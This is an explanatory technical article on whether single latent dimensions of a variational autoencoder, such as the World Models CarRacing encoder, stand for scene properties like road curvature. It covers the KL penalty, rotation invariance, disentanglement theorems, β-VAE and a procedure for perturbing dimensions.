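# Testing whether single dimensions of a learned visual code stand for scene properties

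## What a visual code is and what it means for one number to stand for a curve

A visual encoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers. The list is the image's code, z, and each number in it is a latent dimension, with the j-th written z_j. A second network, the decoder, turns a code back into an image, called the reconstruction. Engineers build such pairs because an image contains far more numbers than a program needs to decide what to do next. A camera frame of a road has thousands of pixel values, but a few numbers could describe the facts a driver steers by, such as where the road edge lies and how sharply the road bends.

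Nobody chooses in advance what each number in the code will mean. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks (the internal numbers, often millions of them, that determine what a network computes) until the reconstructions resemble the originals, and any order in the code results from that process. Suppose someone later changes one number by hand, decodes the altered code, and sees the road in the picture bend to the left. The curvature of the road is a scene property, meaning a fact about the pictured scene that can be stated and measured without the network. Saying that the number "stands for" this curvature could mean several different things, and seeing the road bend once is not enough to settle whether they are true.

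### The World Models agent

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent small enough to examine part by part, and many people have since rebuilt it. It drives in CarRacing-v0, a racing game seen from above. The game generates a new track for every trial and rewards the agent for visiting as many track tiles as possible in the least time. At each step the agent sets three values: steering, acceleration and brake. The game counts as solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive trials, which leaves room for very few driving mistakes.

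The encoder receives each frame as 64 by 64 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 12,288 numbers in all. Four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, reduce these to a code of 32 numbers, 384 times fewer. The decoder uses four layers to turn the code back into a picture. For training, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded the frames from 10,000 drives by an agent acting at random. The code therefore fits the views a random driver encounters, which may differ from those a competent driver sees.

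Two further parts act on the code. One is a memory network, which carries an internal state h of 256 numbers from step to step; it takes the current code and action and outputs a probability distribution over the next code. The other is the controller, the part that turns the code into actions. It is a single linear formula:

a = W[z h] + b

Here [z h] is the code and the memory state joined into one list of 288 numbers, W holds one weight for each pairing of an input with an action, and b adds a constant to each action. The controller has 867 parameters (three actions times 288 inputs, plus three constants), compared with 4,348,547 in the encoder and decoder together. Ha and Schmidhuber kept it this small so that an evolutionary search, which tries out a population of candidate weights and moves towards the ones that score well, could find good values. They used the game's score only in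 this search and trained the encoder and the memory network on frames and actions alone.

The controller averaged 632 ± 251 points over 100 random tracks when the code was its only input (the figure after ± is the spread across trials). The car wobbled and missed the sharper corners. Adding a layer of 40 units between code and action raised the score to 788 ± 141. When the linear controller received the memory state as well as the code, it scored 906 ± 21 and solved the game. A later reproduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *World Models*, reports 915.9 on a newer version of the game.

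The score of 632 shows that 32 numbers taken from a single frame hold enough information about the road for a weighted sum to keep the car on much of the track. The rise to 788, with no new input, suggests that some of the information the controller needed was already in the code, but a weighted sum could not extract it. Both scores come from using the whole code, so neither shows which dimensions represent the curve or gives a reason to think that one dimension is devoted to it.

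### The variational autoencoder

The encoder and decoder of the racing agent form a variational autoencoder, a design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. A plain autoencoder maps an image to one point. A variational one maps it to a small cloud of points: for each dimension j, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. The racing encoder thus really produces 64 numbers, 32 means and 32 spreads, and the code comes from a random draw:

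z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, with ε_j drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1

Writing the draw this way puts all the randomness into ε_j. The mean and the spread then enter by addition and multiplication, so the training procedure can compute how a small change in either would alter the error. Because the draw is random, encoding the same frame twice gives two slightly different codes.

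σ_j is the posterior spread of the dimension, the encoder's stated uncertainty about z_j for one image. It is easy to confuse with the dataset spread, the standard deviation of z_j across many images. A dimension that follows the curve of the road closely would have a large dataset spread, since roads differ, and a small posterior spread, since any one frame pins the curve down.

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The reconstruction term measures how far the output picture departs from the input; Ha and Schmidhuber used the squared difference between pixel values. The penalty term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the encoder's cloud for an image with a fixed target, the normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is the same for every image and every dimension. For one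 dimension it comes to

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

To derive the formula, let q be the encoder's distribution and p the target. The divergence is the average of ln q(z) − ln p(z) over draws of z from q. For the target, ln p(z) = −½ ln 2π − ½z², and the average of z² under q is μ² + σ², so the average of ln p(z) is −½ ln 2π − ½(μ² + σ²). For the encoder's distribution, ln q(z) = −½ ln 2π − ½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/2σ², and the last term averages to −½. Subtracting the average of ln p(z) from the average of ln q(z) gives the formula above. Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the general formula for any two normal distributions and recover this one by fixing the target. Kingma and Welling make the encoder's noise independent across dimensions, which they call a simplifying choice, so the penalty for a whole code is the sum of the penalties for its dimensions.

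The penalty is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1. Shrinking σ to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0 raises it to 1.81, and also moving the mean to 2 raises it to 3.81. A dimension that encodes a definite fact about the image needs both a small σ and a mean away from zero, and each adds to the penalty. Training therefore keeps the dimension informative only where encoding that fact lowers the reconstruction error by more than the penalty.

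If a dimension doesn't improve reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, it drifts to μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image. Its value is then pure noise, which the decoder learns to ignore, and the dimension is called inactive. Changing an inactive dimension by hand has no effect on the picture, but this doesn't show that the network has no representation of a curve. Kingma and Welling found that giving their models more latent dimensions than necessary did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the same penalty.

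Model builders often weight the loss terms or add others. In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) trained a model, also with a 32-number code, on five hours of real driving footage. They multiplied the reconstruction term by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.001, and added a third term, with weight 0.066, for the error in predicted steering. Steering error therefore shaped their encoder directly, unlike in the racing agent. But neither loss has a term that measures curvature or road edges, so if a dimension corresponds to such a property, something else about the training or the data has to explain it.

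### The slider demo

In the interactive web edition of *World Models*, a reader can load a randomly chosen screenshot, which the page encodes and reconstructs, and then move sliders to change the numbers in z while the picture updates. The reader can also randomise the whole code to see what kinds of pictures the decoder can make. The paper describes these controls in its car-racing section, but on the web page the instructions accompany the demo for the study's other game, a scenario from the first-person shooter Doom in which the agent dodges fireballs. The code for that game has 64 numbers.

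Ha and Schmidhuber don't say what any individual slider means. They come closest in a caption under the racing reconstructions, where they say that z captures the essence of each frame, but this describes all 32 numbers together. A reader who interprets one number as the curve may be right, but the paper contains no evidence for that interpretation.

The paper does warn about what the code as a whole keeps and loses. Ha and Schmidhuber's conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), repeats the warning. In Doom, the autoencoder reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which do not matter for dodging fireballs. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the agent earns its reward for visiting. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to training the encoder without reference to the task. Squared pixel error weights wall and road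 pixels equally, and missing a bold pattern over a large area adds more error than missing faint marks on grey tarmac. They suggest training the encoder together with a memory network that predicts reward, though this would make the encoder harder to reuse for another task.

So the quality of a reconstruction doesn't show whether the code is useful to the agent. The Doom reconstructions also got the number of monsters wrong, but the agent still survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the game.

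When a detail is missing from a reconstruction, the encoder may have dropped it or the decoder may be unable to draw it. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) offers a way to distinguish these cases. The experimenters evolved the same kind of racing agent, froze the encoder of a champion, and only then trained a decoder on its codes. The decoder learned to reconstruct different stretches of track, but it could not do so when they repeated the exercise with a first-generation encoder, whose weights were still random. The champion's codes therefore held information about the track before the decoder was trained. A decoder added this way is a tool for inspecting the code, and the car drives the same without it.

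### Four claims inside one sentence

Suppose someone reports, after some time with the sliders, that dimension 7 stands for the curve ahead. To make this checkable, we can define curvature as one divided by the radius of the road's centre line at a fixed distance in front of the car, positive for left bends. We can then split the report into four claims.

| Claim | What has to be the case | Where to look |
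|---|---|---|
| Encoding | z_7 changes when the curvature changes in the image | Encoder |
| Decoding | The curvature in the reconstruction changes when z_7 changes | Decoder |
| Use | The actions or predictions depend on z_7, and do so because of the curvature | Controller or memory network |
| One-to-one match | z_7 carries the curvature and no other property, and no other dimension carries the curvature | All dimensions, in the encoder or the decoder |

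A slider tests the decoding claim for one starting image, over the slider's range. People tend to assume the other three claims as well, because all four would be true in a tidy system. But one claim can fail while the others hold, as some invented cases show.

Suppose all four claims hold for an agent trained only in daylight, and the agent is then driven at night. On dark frames the encoder returns nearly the same z_7 whether the road is straight or curved, so the encoding claim is false for those images. The decoder hasn't changed, so the z_7 slider still bends the road and nothing else, and no other slider bends it. The controller hasn't changed either, and it still steers in response to z_7, with a weight it learned when z_7 followed the curve. Testing the sliders would reveal no fault, but the car would leave the road at the first bend. World Models includes a real setting without the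 encoder, in which Ha and Schmidhuber ran the controller inside what they call a dream. There, the memory network generates each next code and the decoder draws it for human viewers, so a dimension can affect the picture and the steering without any camera image being involved.

The decoding claim can fail on its own in a model with a steering term in its loss, like the one that Bairouk and colleagues trained. The steering error could push the encoder to store the curvature of the distant road only in z_7, and the controller could steer by it. Because the distant road covers perhaps a dozen pixels, errors there would add little to the reconstruction term, and the decoder could draw the same grey smear at every value of z_7. Someone who drags the slider would then see no change and dismiss z_7 as inactive, even though the controller uses it to steer round the corner.

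The use claim can fail even when the encoder records the curve in z_7 and the slider produces a clean bend. Suppose a slow car drives on gentle tracks with a controller that receives only the code. The distance to the road edge, held in z_12, is enough to keep the car on the road, and the controller's weight on z_7 is zero. The car would drive identically if z_7 were fixed at one value. A nonzero weight would not be enough to establish the claim, because an evolutionary search can leave a small weight that never affected the score. The steering would then depend on z_7, but not because z_7 records the curve.

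The one-to-one match can fail in two ways. First, the encoder might raise z_7 for both left bends and bright grass. Then z_7 still follows the curve, but moving its slider lightens the verge as well as bending the road, and a controller that uses z_7 to steer through bends also steers left when it encounters a sunlit field. Second, the encoder might divide curvature between z_7 and z_19, so that holding z_7 at zero removes only part of the bend. The first failure occurs in trained models. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), an autoencoder for recorded driving manoeuvres encodes a vehicle's starting speed and final speed in the same dimension.

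Published work on driving models seldom distinguishes the four claims, though it often contains evidence on more than one. Bairouk and colleagues moved each of their 32 dimensions up and down and decoded the results. Some dimensions altered road edges in the picture and others altered the outlines of vehicles, which is evidence on decoding. Separately, they passed the altered codes to the steering network and recorded how far its output moved, which is evidence that steering depends on the dimensions. They then describe the dimensions as having "semantic relevance to the model's function". For that to follow, the steering would have to move because of the road edge, and not because of something else that changed with it. Neither calculation tests this, since they changed the whole of z_j at once in both, and measured the picture in one and the steering in the other.

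## When training lines up a dimension with a property

No term in the racing agent's loss ties a single number in the code to a property. A tester's expectations for any one number should therefore depend on whether training favors some ways of arranging the same information over others.

### A rotated code that draws the same pictures

Take an idealised code for a simple road. z_1 sets the curvature and z_2 sets the car's sideways offset from the middle of the road. Across the dataset the two numbers are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the penalty term prefers. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

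z_1′ = (z_1 + z_2)/√2

z_2′ = (z_2 − z_1)/√2

Two more formulas recover the old numbers:

z_1 = (z_1′ − z_2′)/√2

z_2 = (z_1′ + z_2′)/√2

A decoder that first applies the recovery formulas and then works as before draws exactly the same picture for every image. But each slider now both bends the road and shifts it sideways. Raising z_1′ by one unit raises the curvature and the offset by 0.71 each. Raising z_2′ by one unit raises the offset by 0.71 and lowers the curvature by 0.71.

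The rotated numbers also fit the target distribution. The variance of z_1′ is ½ + ½ = 1, the covariance of z_1′ and z_2′ is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and jointly normal numbers with zero covariance are independent. So the independence of two dimensions is not evidence that either stands for a property.

The agent's score is also the same for both codes. If a linear controller gives z_1 the weight w_1 and z_2 the weight w_2, then the weights (w_1 + w_2)/√2 and (w_2 − w_1)/√2 produce identical steering from the rotated code. Someone who watches only the curvature while moving z_1′ will see it change smoothly and may report a success. The encoding and decoding claims do hold for z_1′ and curvature, but the one-to-one match fails, and the tester can detect this only by also measuring the offset.

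### The impossibility theorem

Researchers call a code disentangled when each dimension follows one property and ignores the rest. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the rotation argument well beyond normal distributions. Their theorem runs as follows. Let d > 1, and let z be a random vector of d numbers whose density is a product, p(z) = p(z_1) × … × p(z_d). Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions f, from the support of z to itself, such that

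- ∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j; and
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u in the support.

The support is the set of values z can take. A bijective function pairs every old code with exactly one new code, so it loses no information. The first condition means that every new number depends on every old number, and the second means that the new code has the same distribution as the old one.

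In the proof, f first passes each z_i through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which makes it standard normal. It multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries, then undoes the first two steps. The 45-degree rotation above is one of infinitely many such matrices.

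Suppose a method learns a perfectly disentangled code from images alone. A second model of the world generates the same images with the same frequencies, but the learned code completely mixes that model's variables. Both worlds give the method the same data, so it must fail in at least one. The theorem covers only factorised distributions, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for others. It also concerns arbitrary worlds, whereas real images may have structure that a particular network or loss happens to exploit. They call for researchers to state such built-in preferences of their methods openly. The theorem does not limit a tester who measures curvature, because the measurement adds information that the training method never had.

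A large experiment in the same work changed how the field interpreted its earlier successes. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, with six training objectives, six penalty strengths for each objective and 50 random seeds for each setting (the seed fixes the random numbers a training run uses). They scored how well single dimensions isolated single properties. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the rest, and a model with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

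They also looked for a way to identify the good runs without labels but found none. Reconstruction error and the size of the penalty showed no consistent relation to the scores. When they chose a setting by its score on one dataset, applied it to another dataset, and judged the result by a different score, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 54.9% of trials. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different scores do not always identify the same codes as disentangled.

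A downloaded racing encoder comes from one training run. Retraining it with a new seed may produce a code that divides up the road differently, or one that captures the same properties in different dimensions. A claim such as "dimension 7 follows the curve" is therefore about one set of trained weights. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) train each model several times and match up the dimensions across runs before they interpret any of them.

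### Why a variational autoencoder prefers some rotations

In practice, variational autoencoders separate properties into single dimensions better than they would if the code's orientation were random, in which case the dimensions would nearly always mix properties. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the encoder. They proved that rotating the code doesn't change the training objective if the encoder may output any distribution over codes. Real encoders, however, follow Kingma and Welling in using independent noise in each dimension. This restriction, known as a diagonal posterior, makes some rotations score worse on the objective than others.

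We can calculate the penalty for rotating the code in the simple road example. For any one image, the decoder and the target distribution together determine how probable it is that each code produced the image. This distribution is the true posterior, which the encoder is trained to approximate. Suppose that in the original code the true posterior is normal, with variance 0.01 for curvature and 0.09 for offset and no correlation between them. The encoder can match it exactly. After the 45-degree rotation, both dimensions have variance 0.05 and their covariance is 0.04. The encoder cannot represent that covariance, so it can no longer match the true posterior exactly.

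To find its best approximation, let Λ be the inverse of the true covariance matrix. When the encoder's means are correct, the KL divergence from its distribution to the true posterior in d dimensions is

½(Σ Λ_jj σ_j² − d − Σ ln σ_j² − ln det Λ)

Setting the derivative with respect to each σ_j² to zero gives σ_j² = 1/Λ_jj. The divergence that remains is half the logarithm of the product of the Λ_jj divided by det Λ. In the original code the diagonal entries of Λ are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.09 = 11.11. Rotation by 45 degrees replaces both with their average, 55.56, and leaves the determinant at 1,111.1. The remaining cost is

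½ ln(55.56² / 1111.1) = 0.51 nats per image

A nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss of a standard variational autoencoder includes this divergence, so training can reduce that term by 0.51 nats on every such image by rotating the code back until its dimensions line up with curvature and offset.

Training favors alignment more strongly when the two variances are more unequal. With a ratio of nine, as here, a code that is only 10 degrees off raises the loss by 0.09 nats, and moving one slider by a unit still changes the other property by 0.17 of a unit. With a ratio of two, even the full 45 degrees raises the loss by just 0.06 nats. If the variances are equal, rotating the code doesn't change the loss, so its orientation is left to chance.

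The tester can therefore compare the posterior spreads before moving any sliders. In the rotated code, the encoder would output a variance of 1/55.56 = 0.018 for both dimensions. If two active dimensions have nearly the same posterior spread, either nothing in training favored one orientation or training settled on a mixed one, and both sliders will probably change the same properties. Clearly different spreads are a better sign, but a dimension can still line up with a direction that has no human name.

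### Principal components are not always properties

The unequal variances come from the decoder. Let the column c_j list the rate at which each pixel changes as z_j increases, and let J be the matrix of these columns. If the decoder is roughly linear near the image and each pixel has independent noise of variance s², then the posterior precision matrix is Λ = I + JᵀJ/s², where I is the identity matrix. A dimension that changes the image strongly has a long column and therefore a small posterior variance. Λ has no off-diagonal entries exactly when the columns are orthogonal, which means that for any two dimensions, multiplying their changes at each pixel and summing over all pixels gives zero.

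In their main theorem, Rolínek and colleagues derive the same condition from the implemented loss. They hold the total penalty fixed and vary the spreads and local rotations of the code to minimise the logarithm of the extra reconstruction error that the encoder's random draws cause. Every local minimum is global, and at each one the columns are orthogonal for every image. The proof assumes that each dimension is either inactive or has a posterior variance far below 1. In their experiments this simplification kept the penalty within 3% of its exact value for at least 90% of training.

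Their worked example is a decoder that turns two numbers into three pixels:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

The squared lengths of the columns are 50 and 3, so noise in the code causes an expected error of 50σ_x² + 3σ_y². If the penalty fixes the product σ_xσ_y at some value k, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) k = 24.5k. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the smallest error to 52.4k. The first code does better because it concentrates precision on x, where a given amount of noise causes the most error. Its columns are not quite orthogonal, and a small rotation to make them so would lower the smallest error to 23.2k.

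Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Rolínek and colleagues conclude that a variational autoencoder performs something like PCA around each image, and ordinary PCA in the linear case.

Their control experiment supports this account. They allowed one model to output correlations between dimensions and changed nothing else. On a dataset of simple white shapes, this model scored 0.12 for isolating properties, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that could not output correlations scored 0.33, and a plain autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. In a second experiment, the data had two underlying properties of equal size, and repeated runs produced codes at arbitrary angles, with a score of 0.51 ± 0.28. Making one property 1.2 times as large raised the score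 to 0.76 ± 0.25, and making it 1.5 times as large raised it to 0.98 ± 0.06. This agrees with the calculation above, in which rotating the code adds no penalty when the variances are equal.

Directions that are orthogonal in pixel space may not match properties that a person would name. For example, changing the car's offset moves the whole road sideways in the picture, and changing the road's curvature moves its distant part. The two changes affect many of the same pixels in the same direction, so they are not orthogonal. A direction orthogonal to a pure shift could move the distant road left and the road near the car slightly right. A tester who finds this direction may call it "the curve" and overlook the movement near the car.

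Correlated properties cause a different problem, because training can line up dimensions with mixtures of them. Suppose that curvature and offset each have variance 1, change the picture equally strongly and affect separate pixels, but correlate at 0.6 because the car runs wide in bends. The direction of greatest variation is then their sum divided by √2, with variance 1.6, and the next is their difference divided by √2, with variance 0.4. PCA returns these two mixtures. Training a variational autoencoder similarly favors mixtures, because its target distribution has no correlations and a code with one number for each property would have them.

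The theorem also applies only locally. The columns are orthogonal at each image, but they can change from one image to the next, so a slider that cleanly bends a straight road may have a different effect on an image taken mid-corner.

### What a heavier penalty changes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made the best-known attempt to encourage alignment without labels. They multiplied the variational autoencoder's penalty term by a number β, usually greater than 1, and changed nothing else. They tested this on 737,280 images of a heart, an oval or a square that varied in position, size and rotation. In each test, they fixed one property, varied the others, and used a simple classifier to identify the fixed property from the differences between the images' codes. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time with β = 4, compared with 61.6% for the ordinary variational autoencoder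 and 84.9% for PCA.

Sliders showed the same contrast. With β = 4, one dimension moved the shape horizontally, another moved it vertically, a third changed its size, and two shared the rotation, apparently as a sine and a cosine. In the ordinary model, nearly every active dimension mixed at least two properties. Higgins and colleagues found that alignment with factors intuitive to humans was very common, but they write that it is "not guaranteed".

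Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, looked for the reason using even simpler images, each a blurred spot on a black background. An ordinary variational autoencoder spread the spot's two coordinates over four dimensions, while a model with β = 150 used only two. Small steps in the ordinary code mostly moved the spot smoothly, but at some boundaries the spot jumped or a second one appeared. A heavy penalty makes the encoder's distributions for different images overlap. Confusing two overlapping images causes less error if they look alike, so training places similar images near each other in the code. Burgess and colleagues noted that this alone would not stop the code from rotating. They suspected that the diagonal posterior fixed its direction, which Rolínek and colleagues later confirmed.

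*Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also separates the two effects by rearranging the loss. It rewrites the β objective as an ordinary one in which the target distribution is raised to the power β and a bonus is added for wider encoder clouds. For a standard normal target, the first change only shrinks the variance to 1/β in every direction, and rotating a cloud does not alter its width, so neither change favours one orientation of the code. In the control experiment of Rolínek and colleagues, the model that could output correlations also had the heavier penalty, but it scored only 0.12.

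The heavier penalty makes the model lose detail. When the reconstruction term is a squared error, dividing the loss by β shows that the new model is equivalent to an ordinary one that assumes β times as much noise in every pixel. The model therefore treats a property that changes few pixels as noise. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) links a higher β to worse reconstructions in general. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some models trained with β = 4 did not represent the rotation of a cube, and their decoders instead drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place.

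To measure the order in which properties enter the code, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true properties of each white shape and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. Below 5 nats it passed on only position. Size began to appear at about 6 nats, and the reconstructions showed the right kind of shape at 15.4 nats and rotation at 23.8. By the same logic, a driving model under a heavy penalty would keep the position of the nearby road edge and drop the distant curve. The tester would then find a dimension that cleanly tracks the edge and none that tracks the curve. Raising β further does not help, because once the code has less capacity than the scene has properties, the remaining dimensions must mix them. Higgins and colleagues found that alignment first rises and then falls as β grows.

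A driving model's position on this curve is hard to determine from its published loss. The weights that Bairouk and colleagues chose look like β = 0.01, but they impose a far heavier penalty if the squared error is averaged over pixels than if it is summed. Higgins and colleagues compare models only after multiplying β by the number of latent dimensions and dividing by the number of input values.

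### Labels

The direct way to get a curvature dimension is to supervise it. If every training image comes with a measured curvature κ, the designer can add the term (z_7 − κ)² to the loss, which trains the encoder to make z_7 follow κ. Amini and colleagues, for example, supervised a dimension for road curvature in a driving model.

Such a dimension matches its label by construction, so finding that z_7 follows the curve shows that the training worked, not how networks organise roads. It also gives no reason to expect that the other 31 dimensions, which had no labels, stand for single properties. The added term does not stop z_19 from carrying curvature too, force the decoder to draw the bend from z_7, or make a controller use z_7. Because z_7 follows whatever the label measures, it will also respond to lane changes on a straight road if the designer computes κ from the steering wheel.

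### Assumptions about causes

Labels are expensive, so theorists have looked for weaker kinds of information that still rule out mixing. Their results, called identifiability theorems, state conditions under which any code that solves the training problem must recover the true variables, except for some harmless ambiguity such as their order.

One approach is to assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, as *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does. If a dimension already depends on a single variable that has at least one cause, this assumption makes the relation between them linear, so the dimension is the variable in different units. But Ong and colleagues also prove that the assumption still allows a dimension to mix variables. Suppose the car runs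 wide in bends, so that its offset is h(curvature) plus noise. A code can store the curvature in one number and offset − h(curvature) in the other. These numbers are independent and satisfy the assumption, but the second is only the part of the offset that the bend does not explain. Its slider would shift the road as expected, but the curvature slider would both bend the road and shift it.

### Actions

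Actions provide more information because different properties respond to them differently. Turning the wheel changes how the offset develops over the next second but does not change the colour of the grass. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove that these differences can be enough to separate the variables. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the next code from the current code and the action without generating an image. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and also rewards spreading out the code's values, to keep the code from discarding information.

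Liu and colleagues model the world as d state variables that change from step to step. Each depends on some of the previous variables, on the action, and on its own independent noise. Their theorem has two main assumptions. First, the function from states to images must be smooth and invertible, so that an image determines the whole state. Second, there must be at least 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways, which means that a certain matrix must be invertible. The matrix is built from the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of each variable's next value, and each column records how these derivatives differ between one action and a reference action. Under these assumptions, each dimension of an optimal code is an invertible function of exactly one state variable.

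These conditions are hard to meet for a car. A single photograph does not show speed, so a state that includes speed violates the first assumption. The second assumption requires 65 suitable actions for 32 variables, which continuous steering and acceleration could supply. But if no action affects a variable, such as the brightness of the grass, its two rows in the matrix are zero and the matrix is not invertible. When the noise is normal, the actions must also change its variance, because the second derivative is −1/σ² and a variance that does not depend on the action also produces rows of zeros.

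In simulations that met the assumptions, Liu and colleagues paired each learned dimension with a true variable and averaged the correlations. The average was 0.86 with five distinct actions and 0.96 with fifty. When they hid some of the observed values, so that observations no longer revealed the whole state, the average fell from 0.96 to 0.53. Recovery of the true variables also got worse when actions changed only the mean or only the variance of the next state.

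They then compared their method with two existing JEPA models in four visual control tasks, and it matched dimensions to variables better in all four. One of the older models shows that a code can contain nearly all the information about a task's state even when its single dimensions don't closely match the state variables. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state almost perfectly from the whole code, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.989, but single dimensions had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the state variables. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, under which a JEPA recovers normally distributed variables up to an orthogonal transformation, so the variables can still be mixed across dimensions as in the 45-degree example.

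The original racing encoder gains nothing from these results, because only the memory network received the actions.

### Known and unknown interventions

An intervention changes the mechanisms that produce one or more variables and leaves the other variables' mechanisms alone, for example by generating new tracks with sharper bends. Comparing images from before and after shows which aspects of the code belong together. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (causal representation learning), by Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), lists six conditions under which earlier theorems show that every variable can be recovered separately when images depend on the variables in a general nonlinear way. The right-hand column applies these conditions to driving.

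| Condition | What it asks of driving data |
|---|---|
| Each intervention changes one variable's mechanism | Some drives change only how curvature arises, others only how offset arises |
| The intervention cuts the variable off from its causes | The offset no longer depends on the bend |
| Interventions come in matched pairs | Two altered versions for every variable |
| The two versions differ almost everywhere | For example, two normal distributions of curvature with different means |
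| Images within each setting are independent | Consecutive video frames do not qualify |
| The number of variables is known | The designer knows how many properties the scenes have |

Acartürk and colleagues replace the first four conditions with two weaker ones. Both concern the active block, their name for the set of variables that the interventions act on. First, the block must contain every direct cause of its variables. Second, the interventions together must change the distribution in as many independent directions as the block has variables. Under these conditions, an intervention may alter several variables at once, and researchers don't need to know which ones.

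The weaker conditions guarantee that the block is separated from everything outside it, but not that its members are separated from one another. If the block consists of curvature and offset, two dimensions of the code will carry those properties and exclude the brightness of the grass, but they may carry any smooth invertible mixture of the two, including the 45-degree rotation. A tester with such a code should expect single sliders to mix curvature and offset, and should examine the two dimensions as a pair. Acartürk and colleagues also tried the method on images of a simulated robot, where the remaining two conditions failed as well, and report that the code retained significant information about the active block.

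## Changing one dimension and reading the reconstruction

Training may or may not have lined up one dimension with the curve of the road, so a tester has to change the dimension and look. The World Models sliders allow anyone to try this on a single picture. A careful version has seven steps:

1. Choose base images that training did not use and that cover the range of scenes, such as straights, bends both ways, and a car near either edge.
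2. Encode each image and keep the means μ as its code.
3. Rank the dimensions by their average KL penalty and set aside the inactive ones.
4. Choose a step δ for each remaining dimension.
5. Decode D(μ + δe_j), where D is the decoder and e_j is a list with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else.
6. Subtract the unperturbed reconstruction, D(μ).
7. Repeat with other steps, negative ones included, on every base image.

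The means matter because a variational encoder normally adds random noise to them. Suppose 20 dimensions each have a posterior spread of 0.05, and the tester encodes a frame once for the baseline and again for the perturbed picture. The two codes will typically be about 0.05 × √2 × √20 = 0.32 apart before the tester changes any dimension. A deliberate step of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from that noise.

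### Setting aside the inactive dimensions

For one dimension and one image, the KL penalty is 3.0 nats at μ = 1 and σ = 0.05, and 0 at μ = 0 and σ = 1. Burgess and colleagues ordered their slider pictures by the penalty's average over the dataset. In a model of coloured shapes, the last two dimensions had a penalty of almost zero, and changing them did not change the picture.

The dimensions a model uses are often easy to separate from those it ignores. In *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, Asperti (2018) trained a 16-dimension model on handwritten digits, and it used only eight dimensions. Across the dataset, the means of those eight had variances between 0.95 and 1.00, and their average posterior variances were between 0.006 and 0.057. The means of the other eight barely varied (a variance of about 0.0001), and their posterior variances were 0.96 or more. When Asperti set those eight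 to zero, the generated digits looked the same.

Published cut-offs for active dimensions can disagree about intermediate cases. *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reports that Burda and colleagues count a dimension as active if the variance of its mean across the data exceeds 0.01. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2023) instead requires a posterior variance below 0.05. That cut-off worked for the paper's own models, whose posterior variances clustered near 0 and 1. But in a model Asperti trained on pictures of small white tiles, eight dimensions had means with variances of 0.80 or more. Five of them had posterior variances above 0.05, so the second rule would discard them even though the first would keep them.

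A high penalty does not guarantee a visible effect either. In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model ten dimensions to represent a simulated flow that two numbers can describe. The dimension with the second-highest penalty hardly changed the output. This can happen if the encoder gives every image the same mean, such as 2, or the same small σ. Either raises the penalty, but a mean that never varies carries no information about the image.

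So the tester should check the penalty along with the dataset spread, and calculate that spread from the means, because random draws from an inactive dimension also have a standard deviation of about 1. In one model that Schwarz and colleagues trained with a heavier penalty, all ten dimensions had a standard deviation near 1 and a penalty near zero.

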